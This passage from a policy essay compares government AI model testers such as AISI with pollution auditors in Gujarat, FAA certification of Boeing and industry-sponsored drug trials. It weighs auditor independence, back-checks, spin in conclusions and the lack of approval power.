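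J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that similar reforms would work for other kinds of audit. Greenstone was more cautious, telling Dizikes (2013) that it would be a mistake to treat American companies' financial reports as exactly like Gujarat's pollution reports, though in both cases the firms pay their own auditors. *Unique study reduces pollution in India*, the article by Dizikes, also reports the objection that a complicated company may need an auditor who knows it well. One proposed answer was to assign auditors at random for five years at a time.

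A private firm that a developer hires to test its model is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors under the old system, so the trial supports the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed. Random assignment and central payment would help AISI less, because no developer appoints it or pays its staff.

Back-checks would be easier for AISI to copy. It examined about 15 models a year in its first two years, so repeating a fifth of its tests would mean retesting about three models a year. A second team would need the same version of each model and should not know the first team's results.

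### Drug trials and their sponsors

When a drug company pays for a trial, it usually helps design the study, often chooses the researchers and may own the data. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, examined whether such sponsorship affects what studies report. The review combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

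| Outcome in sponsored studies compared with others | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product appeared effective | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not graded in the summary |

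If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The review does not settle whether sponsorship affects findings about harms, because the interval ranges from a large effect in one direction to a large effect in the other.

Weaker methods in the sponsored studies do not explain the difference. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and independent studies in how well they assigned patients at random, concealed the assignment, followed patients up and reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

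A perfectly randomised and blinded trial can still favour its sponsor, because these checks hardly affect the choice of question. A company can test its new drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the best existing treatment, or it can give the rival drug at too low a dose. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the other routes to bias that the reviewers had in mind, including how researchers analyse data and put "spin" on their conclusions. Conclusions matched results less well in sponsored studies, which is some evidence of spin.

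Part of the difference may arise without any bias, because companies pay for large trials of the drugs they expect to succeed and drop the others early. The review cannot show how much of the difference this explains. Its senior author, Lisa Bero, told Medical Xpress that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review itself graded its evidence as moderate and low.

Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly are more useful here, because sponsors' expectations of success cannot explain results in which each drug beats the other. In 2006, the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and his colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. The overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the company-sponsored trials. Different sponsors got opposite results for the same pairs of drugs, which is hard to explain unless sponsorship affected the trials' design or reporting.

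Unlike a sponsored researcher, AISI chooses its own questions, and developers do not fund its tests. The medical evidence applies more directly to developers' own safety reports, and to outside studies that use donated credits, than to AISI. But it also points to a risk in checking AISI's work. An auditor who counted test runs and confirmed that AISI had analysed them correctly could miss a question that AISI never asked because it lacked the necessary access.

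Spin would be easier to look for. The auditor could give independent experts the results of several AISI tests, without AISI's conclusions, and ask them to write their own. If AISI's were consistently milder than the experts', someone should find out why.

### How AI evaluators compare

AISI and the American center have different weaknesses from the older bodies:

| Body or arrangement | Can the company withdraw what it supplies? | Can it choose the examiner? | Can it see the result first? | Can the public body refuse approval? |
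|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, before the 2020 law | In theory, but its certificate would take longer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FDA | Not without giving up the review | No | It sees its own trial data first | Yes |
| Gujarat's old audits | Yes, by hiring another auditor | Yes | Probably | The regulator could close the factory |
| Gujarat's new audits | No | No | Unknown | The regulator could close the factory |
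| Sponsored drug trials | Yes | Often | Often | Researchers cannot, but drug regulators can |
| AISI | Yes | No, but it can keep AISI from testing | Often, though its rights over drafts are unknown | No |
| The American center | Yes | No, but it can keep the center from testing | Often, though its rights over drafts are unknown | No |
| The EU's AI Office | Not lawfully, once the Commission demands access | No | Unknown | Not before release, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

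Because developers can withdraw access to their models, AISI partly resembles an auditor under Gujarat's old system, who could lose next year's work by writing an honest report. But the auditor lost income, while an AISI evaluator who loses access to a model keeps her salary and can test something else. Firms also had many auditors willing to replace an honest one, whereas a developer that wants a government's opinion has very few bodies to choose from.

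AISI fares better than the FAA on who chooses the examiner. Boeing's managers could affect the careers of the people who checked Boeing's planes. OpenAI has no such power over AISI's staff, except those who hope to work for OpenAI. If developers began lending engineers to AISI to test the developers' own models, the FAA's experience would become much more relevant.

### What changes without approval power

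Boeing and the drug companies need a public body's permission to sell their products, so they cannot stop cooperating, however much they dislike the examiner. OpenAI can release a model in Britain without AISI's permission, so it loses little by refusing a test. A tester without approval power therefore has more reason to fear losing access than the FAA or the FDA does.

However, companies have less to gain from influencing a tester like AISI. A lenient FAA decision let Boeing sell a plane worth billions of dollars, whereas a lenient AISI report does not open any market. AISI is therefore not necessarily as compromised as the FAA was.

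Approval power also affects what an honest finding achieves. In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the factories. Developers have fixed flaws that AISI and the American center reported even though neither body could punish them, but those repairs were minor compared with delaying a major release. There is no public example of a developer delaying a major release, or making a comparable sacrifice, because of a voluntary test, so the Gujarat result is a poor guide to what better AI testing would achieve without enforcement.

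The older cases are also easier to measure. An engineer can go back to a chimney with the same instrument and learn whether the auditor lied, but two competent teams can disagree about how dangerous an AI model is because they used different prompts or gave it different amounts of computing power. Carpenter and colleagues had hundreds of drugs with years of safety records, whereas AISI has tested dozens of models, and developers often replace a model within months. A few back-checks might reveal a bias as large as the one in Gujarat, but probably not one as small as the difference in the Cochrane review.

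The grounding of the 737 MAX offers some support for having more than one public tester. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did. They had relied largely on the FAA's work to certify it, but they depended less on Boeing. The EU is also home to Boeing's main competitor, so independence from Boeing was not the only difference. All three also had the legal power to ban the plane from their airspace, so they could act on their own judgment. British ministers would have no similar power to keep an American model off the market if AISI judged it more harshly than the US government did.
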